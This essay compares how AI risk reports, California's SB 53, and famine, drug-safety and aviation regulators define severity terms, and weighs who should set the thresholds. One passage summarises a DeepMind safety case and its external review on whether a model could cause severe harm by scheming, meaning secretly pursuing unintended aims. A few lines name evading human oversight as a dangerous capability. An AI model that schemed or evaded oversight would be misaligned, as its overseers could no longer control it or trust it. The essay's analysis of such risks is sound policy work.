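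The law firm Goodwin (2025) kept the casualty wording and the single incident but wrote that the use of a model "could cause" the harm, which is a stronger claim than saying it could contribute. If a model supplies one missing step in making a nerve agent and terrorists do everything else, the model has contributed to the deaths, but many people would say the terrorists caused them. The firm then notes that the law excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, so a careful reader can work out the original meaning.

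To see how much these changes matter, suppose a model does one of the things that the law requires, such as evading its developer's control, and causes little property damage. The three summaries, read literally, then classify the following cases differently:

| Case | SB 53 | Committee synopsis | Johnson | Goodwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths and 40 serious injuries in one incident | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
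| Exactly 50 deaths in one incident, no injuries | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 deaths and 200 sprains and bruises in one incident | No | No | Yes | No |
| 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The largest of these errors is probably leaving out serious injuries. If an incident seriously injures three people for each one it kills, it passes the law's threshold at 13 deaths, because 13 deaths and 39 injuries make 52 victims. A reader of the synopsis would think the threshold was 51 deaths, almost four times as many. The difference between "more than 50" and "50 or more" is one person and will hardly ever matter.

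These writers left out conditions to save space, not to mislead anyone, but the missing conditions can determine whether a case counts. A company that relied on the committee's synopsis to decide which risks to assess would miss some that the law covers.

### One Spanish word for "severe" and "serious"

A UN report also has to work in several languages. The United Nations' *Informe preliminar del Panel Científico Internacional Independiente sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the Spanish edition of the panel's report, translates "catastrophic" directly, as *catastrófico*. The other words change more:

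| English edition | Spanish edition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "severe" mental health incidents | *graves* | Same word as for "serious" |
| "serious" consequences of medical errors | *graves* | Same word as for "severe" |
| Flattery by chatbots as a "prominent" failure | *grave* | A well-known failure becomes a serious one |
| "high-consequence" industries | *de alto riesgo* (high-risk) | Severity becomes risk |
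| AI agents "may lead to" benefits | *pueden* (may) | None |
| The gap "may lead to" catastrophic outcomes | *podría* (could, might) | Slightly more tentative |
| "assurance" of safety | *garantía* | Same word as for "guarantee" |

In Spanish, *grave* is the natural translation of both "severe" and "serious". Little is lost here, because the English edition uses the two words for similar harms. But if a panel ranked harms on a scale with "serious" on one level and "severe" on the next, a Spanish translator would need a second word, and readers would need a definition to know which was worse.

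"High-risk" is a clearer mistake. The panel was comparing AI with mature industries where accidents have large consequences, presumably including aviation. Flying is high-consequence but low-risk, because crashes are terrible but very rare. The Spanish phrase adds probability to the English one, which refers only to severity.

Surprisingly, the executive summary translates "may lead to" in two ways. The translators used *pueden*, the ordinary present tense, for economic and scientific benefits, and the conditional *podría*, which usually sounds a little less certain, for catastrophe. The difference is small, and translators vary their verbs for style. Still, a Spanish reader could think the panel was more confident about the benefits than about the danger, which the English verbs don't support.

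In English, an engineer can give some assurance that a system is safe, backed by evidence, without guaranteeing it. The United Nations translators use the Spanish word *garantía* both for the assurance that depends on developers' goodwill and for the scientific guarantees that don't exist. This makes it harder for Spanish readers to tell reasonable confidence from a promise.

"Safety" has a similar difficulty. Spanish uses *seguridad* for protection from both accidents and attackers, so the UK government's *Informe internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA* (2025), a summary of the first *International AI Safety Report*, could equally be about AI security. French has two words, but the translators seem to have been unsure which to use. The UK government titled the 2024 interim version *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée* and its 2025 successor *Rapport international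 sur la sûreté de l'IA*, but the header on the same page as the second title used *sécurité*.

In the French nuclear industry, *sûreté* means preventing accidents. At French airports, it means protection against terrorists and other criminals, and *sécurité* is the word for preventing accidents. A French official's first guess about the report's subject could therefore depend on which industry they used to regulate. Either guess would be partly right, because the report's definition of safety covers both misuse and malfunctions.

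### What a definition would have changed

If the UN panel had defined a catastrophic outcome as a single event that kills more than 10,000 people, readers would have known that an ordinary fraud, which is among the panel's examples of malicious use, doesn't count. A ministry that sets its own threshold at a million deaths would have seen that the panel's was lower. The number would also have meant the same thing in a Spanish translation.

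The definition of a word like "severe" would have to be next to the word. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) tested this with probability words in 24 countries and 17 languages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but members of the public tended to read its probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers. Journalists on a deadline would probably miss a severity threshold in a glossary, because few of them look up a word they think they know.

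But even a definition in the right place would not have turned Bengio's statement into the panel's finding, or restored the conditions that the headlines left out. Nor would it have helped readers who took "cannot guarantee" to mean "probably will", because they misjudged the probability and could do the same for an event with exactly 10,000 deaths. The definition might even make things worse. A headline writer could use it to write that AI could kill 10,000 people, which is more vivid than "catastrophic harm" but gives no more information about how likely it is. If severity affects readers of AI risk findings as it affected Harris and Corner's participants, they would also think the event more probable than the panel meant.

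To prevent that mistake, the panel would need to give a probability or say plainly that it can't estimate one. The press release could have quoted Bengio and added one sentence saying that the panel had not found catastrophe to be likely or unlikely.

The summaries of SB 53 show that people will shorten a numerical definition too, but anyone can catch the error by comparing "50 deaths" with the text of the law. Two writers can use "catastrophic" for harms of quite different sizes without anybody noticing. A shorter definition would give people less to leave out. "More than 50 deaths" is hard to misquote, but it excludes an incident that paralyses 500 people and kills nobody. A panel that wants journalists to repeat its definition correctly may have to accept one that is somewhat cruder than its members would like.

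## Famine, side effects and aircraft failures: words that experts defined in advance

Experts on hunger, medicines and aircraft long ago defined the words "famine", "serious" and "catastrophic". Their official documents give a written test for each word, and somebody is supposed to act when a case meets it. The tests have had problems, and a definition of "severe" for AI would probably have some of the same ones.

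### The thresholds for famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a partnership of governments, UN agencies and aid organisations that rates hunger in five phases. A household in the worst phase is in "Catastrophe", and an area in the worst phase is in "Famine". Under the definition of the IPC (2025), an area has to pass all of these thresholds to be in famine:

| Measure | Threshold |
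|---|---|
| Food | At least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food |
| Child malnutrition | At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished |
| Deaths | At least 2 in every 10,000 people die each day |

Deaths count towards a famine classification only if they come from starvation or from the effects of malnutrition and disease, according to FEWS NET (2024), a US-funded famine warning network, so people killed by bombs are excluded. In a population of 500,000, the threshold for deaths is 100 a day. If an area clearly passes two of the three famine thresholds and probably passes the third, analysts can classify it as "Famine with reasonable evidence".

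The thresholds are shares and rates, so they measure how intense a disaster is, not how large. A district of 50,000 people where 11 die each day can be in famine, but a region of five million where 950 die each day can't, because its daily death rate is only 1.9 per 10,000.

Famine has a numerical definition, which makes the word precise but not neutral. UN News (2024) describes famine as "essentially a technical term", and in the same article Arif Husain, chief economist of the World Food Programme, says it is, in a way, an admission of collective failure.

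A second group of experts normally reviews a famine finding before publication. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) consists of food and nutrition specialists who took no part in the original analysis. It reviews a case when local analysts find famine or can't agree whether there is one, or when the IPC's central office or a partner organisation asks. A preparation team first checks the data, and the committee then confirms or rejects the classification.

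For Gaza in 2025, the review took from August 4 to August 22. The committee estimated that child malnutrition in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, was doubling about every four weeks. At that rate, it would have risen by more than half during the review.

### The dispute over Gaza

The committee found famine, with reasonable evidence, in one of the four governorates that the analysts had assessed:

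| Governorate | Households in "Catastrophe" | Malnourished children, by arm measurement | Deaths | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Gaza | 40% | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | None |
| Gaza | 30% | Above 15% | Committee infers that they pass the threshold | Famine |
| Deir al-Balah | 25% | 9% | Committee judges them below the threshold | Emergency |
| Khan Younis | 20% | Below 15% | Committee judges them below the threshold | Emergency |

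COGAT (the Israeli defence body that oversees aid entering Gaza) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) rejected the finding. The flaws they listed included "misuse" of the 15% threshold for child malnutrition. They said the IPC's formal response, published on August 30, only added new problems.

The 15% and the better-known 30% are thresholds for different measurements. Health workers can compare a child's weight with the normal weight for that height, or they can measure the child's upper arm with a tape, which is quicker but finds fewer malnourished children. The IPC accepts both, with a threshold of 30% for weight and 15% for arm measurements, and prefers weight when both are available. Nobody had been able to carry out a weight survey in Gaza, so the committee used arm measurements.

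In its report, the committee defends the lower number by citing a published comparison of surveys from the Middle East, in which malnutrition was typically 1.9 times as common when measured by weight as when measured by arm. At that ratio, 15% by arm corresponds to 28.5% by weight. The committee had also used arm measurements in its earlier reviews of Gaza, without finding famine under way in any of them, so it didn't switch to an easier test in August 2025.

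The criticism still has some merit. The ratio comes from other populations, and if Gaza's were 1.5, 15% by arm measurement would mean only 22.5% by weight. Under the IPC's own rules, passing 15% by arm measurement isn't enough to distinguish famine from the phase below, so the committee had to weigh other evidence. The children also weren't a random sample. The committee thinks the figures understate malnutrition because many of the children were receiving nutritional supplements. But some of the measurements came from health facilities, where sick children are more common, which could raise the figures.

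If malnutrition doubles every four weeks, in line with the committee's trend, an area that passes 15% by arm measurement will pass 30% by the same measure four weeks later. A critic who accepted the trend but insisted on the higher threshold would therefore be disputing whether the famine began in August or September. To reject the finding altogether, a critic has to challenge the trend or the evidence on food and deaths.

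### Waiting for people to die

The evidence on deaths was the weakest part of the finding. By August 15, Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition or starvation and was reporting about six a day for the whole Strip, far below the threshold of 100 a day for every 500,000 people. The committee argues that the ministry missed most such deaths, because many people die at home and doctors may record an injury as the cause when a malnourished patient fails to recover from it. This is plausible, but nobody had surveyed deaths during the relevant weeks, so the committee relied on expert judgment, as the phrase "with reasonable evidence" indicates.

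A war or blockade that causes hunger can also prevent people from measuring it. The committee thought conditions in North Gaza were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse, but had too little evidence to recommend a classification. North Gaza therefore had no rating, even though it may have been the worst-off area. FEWS NET (2025) warned that famine might be under way there too.

Even where people can count deaths, the count confirms a famine too late for food to help those who died. In Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul*, the epidemiologist L.H. Lumey adds that the mortality thresholds were designed for rural Africa and don't suit middle-income cities. Lumey and colleagues want the IPC to use earlier signs of famine.

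The figures for Gaza support part of this objection. Husain describes the death threshold as a doubling of the average rate, which implies that about 1 in 10,000 people normally die each day. The committee cites research that found roughly that rate in Gaza between October 2023 and January 2025, including violent deaths. That was already many times the pre-war rate. The same threshold can therefore be a doubling of the normal death rate in one country and a much larger increase in another.

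A defined threshold can also delay help to areas just below it. In Deir al-Balah, 9% of children were malnourished by arm measurement, which the IPC rates as "Serious", two levels below the worst. If that share doubled every six weeks, as the committee estimated, it would pass 15% in less than five weeks. A donor who waited for the word "famine" would have lost those weeks. The committee warns that small improvements could move an area just out of famine and so delay urgent action, while leaving people even more exposed to the next collapse.

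The Ethiopian region of Tigray may be the worst example. The World Peace Foundation (2024) lists it as classified at "Risk of Famine" in July 2021 and gives a figure of 336,000 for 2020 to 2022, which appears to be an estimate of deaths. Some of those people may have died of causes other than hunger, but a government that acted only on findings of famine would have had no reason to act.

Although the committee classified the famine using a set definition, its report also includes judgments. The committee calls for "maximum pressure" for a ceasefire and describes further delay as "totally unacceptable". It uses "catastrophe" both for the defined household phase and, in the ordinary sense, for the whole situation in Gaza. The IPC leaves official declarations of famine to governments and bodies such as the UN (Kekatos, 2025, *Famine determined in parts of Gaza, 500,000 experiencing 'catastrophic'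 hunger*). COGAT and Israel's foreign ministry nonetheless called the finding a declaration.

### A severe headache and a mild heart attack

Drug regulators use "severe" and "serious" to mean different things. The International Conference on Harmonisation, which brought together regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States, agreed on the distinction in a 1994 guideline. The FDA published it in the US as *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995).

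"Severe" describes the intensity of a harmful event in a patient who has taken a medicine, while "serious" depends on the outcome. An event is serious if it causes death, threatens the patient's life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. The guideline's example of a severe event that is not serious is a severe headache, which can be very painful but pass within hours. A heart attack that doctors grade as mild is still serious if the patient has to stay in hospital.

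Regulators needed to distinguish "serious" from "severe" because they wanted companies to report dangerous reactions quickly. If the duty to report depended on intensity, a company could argue about whether a patient's pain was moderate or severe, but a hospital admission is on record. Companies must report a reaction that is serious and unexpected if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, meaning that nobody can rule the drug out. During clinical trials, they have seven days to notify regulators if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days otherwise.

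A side effect is "life-threatening" only if the patient was in danger of dying when it happened. It doesn't count merely because a worse version could have been fatal. Reports on AI risk often use "severe" for harm that hasn't happened, which is the kind of use this rule excludes.

Outcomes such as hospital admission don't always show whether a reaction is serious, because one doctor may admit a patient with a bad allergic reaction while another treats the same reaction at home. The guideline therefore lets experts use their judgment to count other important medical events as serious, such as an allergic reaction in the lungs that needs intensive treatment at home. Severity also affects whether a reaction counts as "unexpected". If a company's documents mention hepatitis and a patient develops a much more violent form of it, the reaction is unexpected.

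In 1995 the FDA's regulations still contained definitions and deadlines that differed from the guideline's, and the FDA told companies to follow the regulations until it had revised them. The guideline recommended dropping the term "side effect" because people had used it for good effects as well as bad ones, but the public still uses it.

The definition of "serious" has lasted much better. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since March 2026, keeps it for drugs already on the market and adds important medical events to the main list. By this definition, the fatal mental health incidents that the UN panel calls "severe" would be "serious", however intense the symptoms were.

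### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies "catastrophic" to failures that haven't happened and, with luck, never will. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, each level of severity has a maximum probability:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
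|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The aviation threshold for "catastrophic" is far below the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53, but a low threshold suits a rule meant to prevent crashes. The rule pairs a severity with a probability, as does the British limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 people.

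A failure that kills two passengers seems to fit both "fatal injuries to a small number" and "two or more deaths", although the permitted probabilities for these two categories differ by a factor of 100. The categories are consistent only if "small number" in the definition of a hazardous failure means one.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. To simplify the analysis, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them:

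10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>

The regulators assumed the figure of 100 conditions for convenience. With 1,000 such conditions, the total would be ten times what they intended. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft built this way have been acceptably safe in service.

The FAA's term "extremely improbable" applies to each failure condition separately, with a limit of about one occurrence per billion flight hours. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type fly a total of 75 million hours before they retire. A single failure condition at that limit would have about a 7% chance of ever occurring, but 100 of them would together cause seven or eight accidents.

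Test flights cannot confirm such a probability, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. But if a single power fault can stop both, the FAA treats this as one failure, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely.

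The manufacturer must also justify the assumptions and data behind its probability calculation, and the FAA won't accept the calculation if experience shows that the failure can occur. Complex software has too many possible states to test them all, so manufacturers use "development assurance", a planned series of checks on the requirements, the design and the finished product. The checks become stricter as the possible effects of a failure become worse, so calling a failure catastrophic determines how much proof the manufacturer must provide.

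It also gives the manufacturer a reason to avoid the word "catastrophic". Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had rated such a malfunction below catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The ban on catastrophic single failures therefore didn't apply, and Boeing let the software rely on one sensor. The definition was clear, but Boeing had misjudged the effects of the failure.

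In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the 2024 guidance does so. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so specialists have to judge whether a crew would notice a failure and cope with it.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The definitions work, as far as they do, because people can measure something, have seen enough cases to learn from, and know what the word is for. They also need a rule for missing evidence:

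| | Famine | "Serious" drug reaction | "Catastrophic" aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Hunger, malnutrition and deaths | The outcome for one patient | Failure rates of parts and effects on the aircraft |
| Repeated cases | Few famines, many hunger surveys | A great many | Few crashes, many failures of parts |
| Agreed use | To alert governments and donors | To start a reporting deadline | To set the proof needed for approval |
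| If evidence is missing | The area may get no classification | The company reports many doubtful cases anyway | The manufacturer must supply it |

AI comes close to meeting these conditions for harm to individual users. Hospitals record deaths and admissions, and chatbots have enough users for cases to recur. A regulator could borrow the drug definition of "serious" almost unchanged and require AI companies to report cases in which the chatbot may reasonably have played a part, without first having to prove that it did. Causation would still be harder to judge than for a drug. Conversation has no standard dose, and a distressed person may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. The drug model fits lost jobs and weaker critical thinking less well, since no hospital record shows when they begin.

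Large disasters meet fewer of the conditions. People can count the deaths afterwards, but there are too few cases to estimate the probability from experience. Aviation engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts, but an AI model has no list of components with known, independent failure rates. A single trick may also defeat several safeguards at once.

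Much of the danger from AI also comes from people who intend harm. The FAA's analysis of outside events, such as lightning and birds, excludes sabotage. If engineers can't estimate how likely trained pilots are to make mistakes, they are unlikely to be able to estimate how likely terrorists are to attack. Nobody could show that a model met a limit of one in a billion for AI-assisted attacks, even though such a limit would look rigorous.

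Even for accidents, the unit of the failure probability would matter. If an AI service handles a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per request would mean about one failure a day, while the same chance per hour of operation would mean one failure in 114,000 years.

Aviation's approach to software is more promising because it requires stricter checks where a failure would be more severe, without requiring a failure rate for every error. An AI regulator could demand more evidence for a model that might help kill thousands of people than for one that might give bad travel advice. But aviation's checks compare a system with written requirements, and nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose chatbot should do. Developers train its behaviour instead of specifying it line by line.

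In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" has an agreed use, which is to determine what large developers must assess and publish. The reports of the two international bodies attach no duty to "severe" or "catastrophic", so even if they set a precise threshold, ministries would still have to decide what to use it for.

Missing evidence may be the hardest problem to solve. AI companies control much of the information about their models, so outsiders may know least about the model that most needs examining, as with North Gaza. If regulators leave unexamined models unclassified, a company can avoid a bad rating by refusing access. Regulators could instead treat a model as dangerous until the company shows otherwise, as the FAA does with aircraft, but they would sometimes hold back a harmless one.

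## Who should set the threshold: panels or governments

The FAA defines "catastrophic" and also decides whether an aircraft may fly. The experts who write the two international AI assessments can only publish reports, so somebody else has to act on any threshold they choose. They could handle a word like "severe" in four ways:

- The panel defines it with a number.
- The panel avoids it, describes the harm and leaves the threshold to governments.
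- The panel reports its results at several thresholds.
- A public process, or a negotiation between several groups, produces a definition that the panel then uses.

### Google DeepMind and its reviewers

The clearest argument about who should set the threshold began with a paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper defines severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately gives no exact threshold.

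They say a self-driving car crash isn't severe, because human drivers have fatal crashes all the time, while the permanent destruction of humanity clearly is. They think society should decide whether a harm between those two is severe, guided by how much risk people will tolerate and what they regard as harm, and that this "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide".

A company has good reasons not to set the threshold itself. If Google DeepMind announced that an accident with 500 deaths wasn't severe, people would ask who had given it the right to decide. They would also suspect it of picking a number that its own products could meet.

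In May 2025, Google DeepMind researchers argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's models, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Outside reviewers objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) that the safety case never defined severe harm. They had expected something like the patient outcomes in medical safety cases or the car industry's injury scales. They also found no explanation of why the case gave no assurance about lesser harms.

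The reviewers knew that Shah and colleagues had left the question to society. They replied that society has reached no consensus, so Google DeepMind has to make clear what scale of harm its safety case covers. They wrote that an external review is not possible without a full definition of the property that the company claims the system has.

They therefore wrote a definition themselves, after looking at New York's RAISE Act and a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, a government body that advises on security. All three definitions concern a single incident:

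| Source | Deaths | Injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50, counting serious injuries | Counted with deaths | Over $1 billion |
| British scale, "severe" level | 101 to 1,000 | Thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |
| The reviewers | 100 to 1,000 | Thousands of casualties | Over $1 billion |

The reviewers' appendix gives the number of deaths as "greater than 100", while the main text gives 100 to 1,000. An incident that kills 5,000 people is therefore severe by the appendix but not by a literal reading of the main text. The British scale's "severe" level presumably stops at 1,000 because the scale has another level above it. The reviewers copied the upper limit without that higher level, though they surely didn't mean to leave out worse disasters.

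Their main point is right, because nobody can check a claim that a model can't cause severe harm without knowing which harms count as severe. But they may have tested a stricter claim than the one Google DeepMind meant to make. Shah and colleagues call severe harm "a very high bar" and exclude any harm that happens regularly. Earthquakes, floods and shipwrecks that kill more than 100 people happen in most years, so an incident with 150 deaths might not count. Google DeepMind could have prevented this confusion by adding a sentence that defined severe harm.

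Excluding harms that happen regularly is a poor substitute for a numerical threshold. If AI-assisted attacks that killed 200 people each began to happen every month, they would no longer count as severe under this definition, even though the problem would be far worse. Shah and colleagues treat severe risks separately for a practical reason, since developers can't wait for such harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. This is a sensible way to choose safety methods, but it doesn't measure how bad a harm is.

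If a panel writes "severe" and leaves the threshold to society, its readers are in much the same position as the reviewers. Each ministry that wants to use the finding has to make up its own definition.

### A number from the panel

A panel could define its terms in one line each, as the reviewers did. For example, it could write, "In this report, 'severe' means that a single event kills at least 100 people." The panel can then use the same definition in its next edition to show whether anything has changed.

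One objection to panels setting the threshold is that experts on AI have no mandate to decide how many deaths are severe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change treats what counts as "dangerous" interference with the climate as a value judgment. A numerical threshold can also make a value judgment look like a measurement. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in a discussion at the 2025 AI summit in Paris acknowledged that thresholds are full of value judgments, and adds that a bias towards numbers can hide this.

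A panel also can't control who copies its threshold. New York adopted California's threshold of 50, and the reviewers of the safety case then consulted New York's law. If the UN panel used 100, lawmakers would probably copy that too, and some would forget that the panel had chosen it for a single report.

The panel can reply that calling a harm severe is a value judgment with or without a number. The number lets readers see the judgment and reject it. If the panel also gives its reasons, people who copy the number will at least know what judgment they are adopting. This reply is weaker if the panel could have described the harm without the word "severe".

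### Leaving thresholds to governments

Governments answer to the people who would suffer the harm, and they have to decide what to do about it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed a statement of their plan to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025. The statement's text is in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

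The ministers named two abilities that could pose severe risks. One is giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and the other is evading human oversight. They didn't say how many deaths would make a risk severe.

A day earlier, 16 companies had made a related promise, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Each company would publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain how it had chosen those thresholds. It would take advice from its home government "as appropriate". It would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

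In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would together set the thresholds at which risks become severe. The companies' thresholds depended on the governments', because a company can't say when a severe risk is intolerable without some idea of which risks are severe.

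After the Seoul summit, twelve AI developers published the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues found so vague about acceptable risk, but the governments don't seem to have produced their shared thresholds. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that the Paris summit ignored the Seoul promises, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* complained that its programme left out any follow-up with the companies. "Ignored" is a little harsh, since the discussion that the OECD describes took place in Paris, but that discussion ended with open questions and no thresholds.

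Calls for limits continued in 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper from September, traces the work on intolerable risk since Seoul through company frameworks, academic research and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for clear and verifiable thresholds. The same month, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In December, Microsoft, one of the 16 companies, used *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) to call for government safety standards and a "conversation about whether the most dangerous AI capabilities should be placed off-limits". Single governments can set numerical thresholds, as California and New York have done in law, but agreeing on a number together is evidently harder.

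Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose risk thresholds, but want companies to start now. In one of their examples, a threshold might require that an AI system not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing *X* amount of damage by more than *Y* percentage points. Here *X* sets the severity and *Y* limits the added probability.

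Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then work out which abilities would push a model past that limit without further safeguards, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those abilities, because testers can measure them more reliably than risk. They want the company to set its limit early, since it has a strong incentive to call any risk acceptable once it has a finished model to sell. A fixed limit also tempts the company to underestimate its risk, so they suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

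How strict a risk limit is depends on how many dangers it covers. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. If a government sets a separate AI threshold for each danger, the total allowed risk will grow with every danger it adds unless it makes each threshold stricter.

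A panel that leaves thresholds to governments may wait a long time for them. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. In the meantime, the panel can still describe harms in plain terms. A ministry with no official threshold can understand a finding that an attack would probably kill between 10 and 1,000 people.

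Avoiding the word still leaves some judgments about severity. Somebody has to choose which risks go into a two-page summary, and presumably leaves out the ones that seem less serious.

### Results at several thresholds

A panel can also avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the probability of exceeding each of several, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. Each government can then use the figure closest to its own standard. A government whose threshold is 300 deaths gets a range, because the probability must lie between the figures for 100 and 1,000. The results also remain useful if governments agree on a threshold years later. Readers can see whether a finding holds under rival standards, as Alexandrova recommends.

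The panel still has to decide what to count and what its lowest threshold should be. If that threshold is 1,000 deaths, the figures may be of little use to a country of 300,000 people, and a labour ministry learns nothing from death counts. Readers can also easily mix up several numbers. A journalist could combine the probability for the lowest threshold with the deaths for the highest, and report a 30% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people when the panel's figure was 2%.

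A panel can deal with part of this by using existing thresholds instead of inventing its own. California's law and the British guideline for industrial accidents both use about 50 deaths, and the expert survey uses a million. The panel could also write the one-sentence version itself instead of leaving it to journalists.

### A definition from a wider process

If the threshold is a value judgment, there is a strong case for asking the people who would live with the result. Experts seem to agree. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements in 2024 and also held a public consultation. Participants generally thought that several groups should set thresholds together, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

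This is decent evidence of what specialists in AI policy think, but the sample was not neutral. Of the 379 experts the researchers invited, 268 belonged to a network run by the OECD, which helped carry out the study. Schuett and colleagues also point out that they never directly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, so the survey may have implied that they were.

Consultation can change what a definition covers. The first draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2024, dealt only with malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After a workshop, written comments and new EU policy documents, the 2025 version added harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses. A small group of weapons experts might never have thought of these harms.

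But a process for setting thresholds can also run for years without producing a number. The experts in the survey agreed that thresholds need justification but not on how to justify them, and they worried about conflicts of interest. The questions also have to suit the people who answer them. OECD's *Seeking your views public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked, among other things, how appropriate thresholds based on computing power were. Few nurses could answer that, but most could say whether a week without a working hospital is worse than losing $1 billion.

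Supporters reply that the first version can be rough. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds. Before the Paris summit, *AI risk thresholds*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed that governments adopt interim thresholds in words and refine them into numbers where possible. It also called for a working group, like the one that wrote the Safety Report, to define key terms. Its examples of such terms include "deception" and "containment", but no word for severity.

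Much the same kind of experts would write both the definitions and the assessments under such a working group. But unlike a panel that defines its own words, the group would write the definitions at governments' request, and governments could change the result. That is a real gain in legitimacy, though perhaps a smaller one than the phrase "public process" suggests.

### One finding written four ways

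Bengio and colleagues' finding that some risks "could be severe if they materialise" covers too many dangers to rewrite in one sentence, so take one of them, an AI-assisted attack on hospitals. Every number below is invented. Suppose a panel believes the following about the next five years:

| Event | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| An AI-assisted attack closes a region's hospitals for a week | 40% |
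| Such an attack kills at least 10 people | 30% |
| Such an attack kills at least 100 people | 10% |
| Such an attack kills at least 1,000 people | 2% |

The probabilities in the last three rows include the chance that the attack happens at all. The panel could report these beliefs in any of these ways:

| Approach | Finding (invented numbers) | Words | Who chose the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined word | "An AI-assisted attack on hospitals could be severe." | 8 | Nobody can tell |
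| Panel's number | "Within five years, there is a 10% chance of a severe AI-assisted attack on hospitals (one that kills at least 100 people)." | 22 | The panel |
| No evaluative word | "Within five years, there is a 40% chance that an AI-assisted attack will close a region's hospitals for a week. Such an attack would probably kill between 10 and 1,000 people." | 31 | Each reader |
| Several thresholds | "Within five years, the chance of an AI-assisted attack on hospitals that kills at least 10 people is 30%. For at least 100 deaths it is 10%, and for at least 1,000 it is 2%." | 35 | Each reader, from the panel's list |
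| Wider process | "Within five years, there is a 25% chance of an AI-assisted attack on hospitals that is severe on the scale governments adopted after public consultation (at least 50 deaths, or 500,000 people without emergency care for three days)." | 38 | Governments, after consultation |

All four rewritten findings are much clearer than the original, and the longest adds only 30 words. The version with the panel's number is the easiest to repeat correctly. Only the version from the wider process counts patients who went without care but survived, because the people consulted in this example thought those patients mattered.

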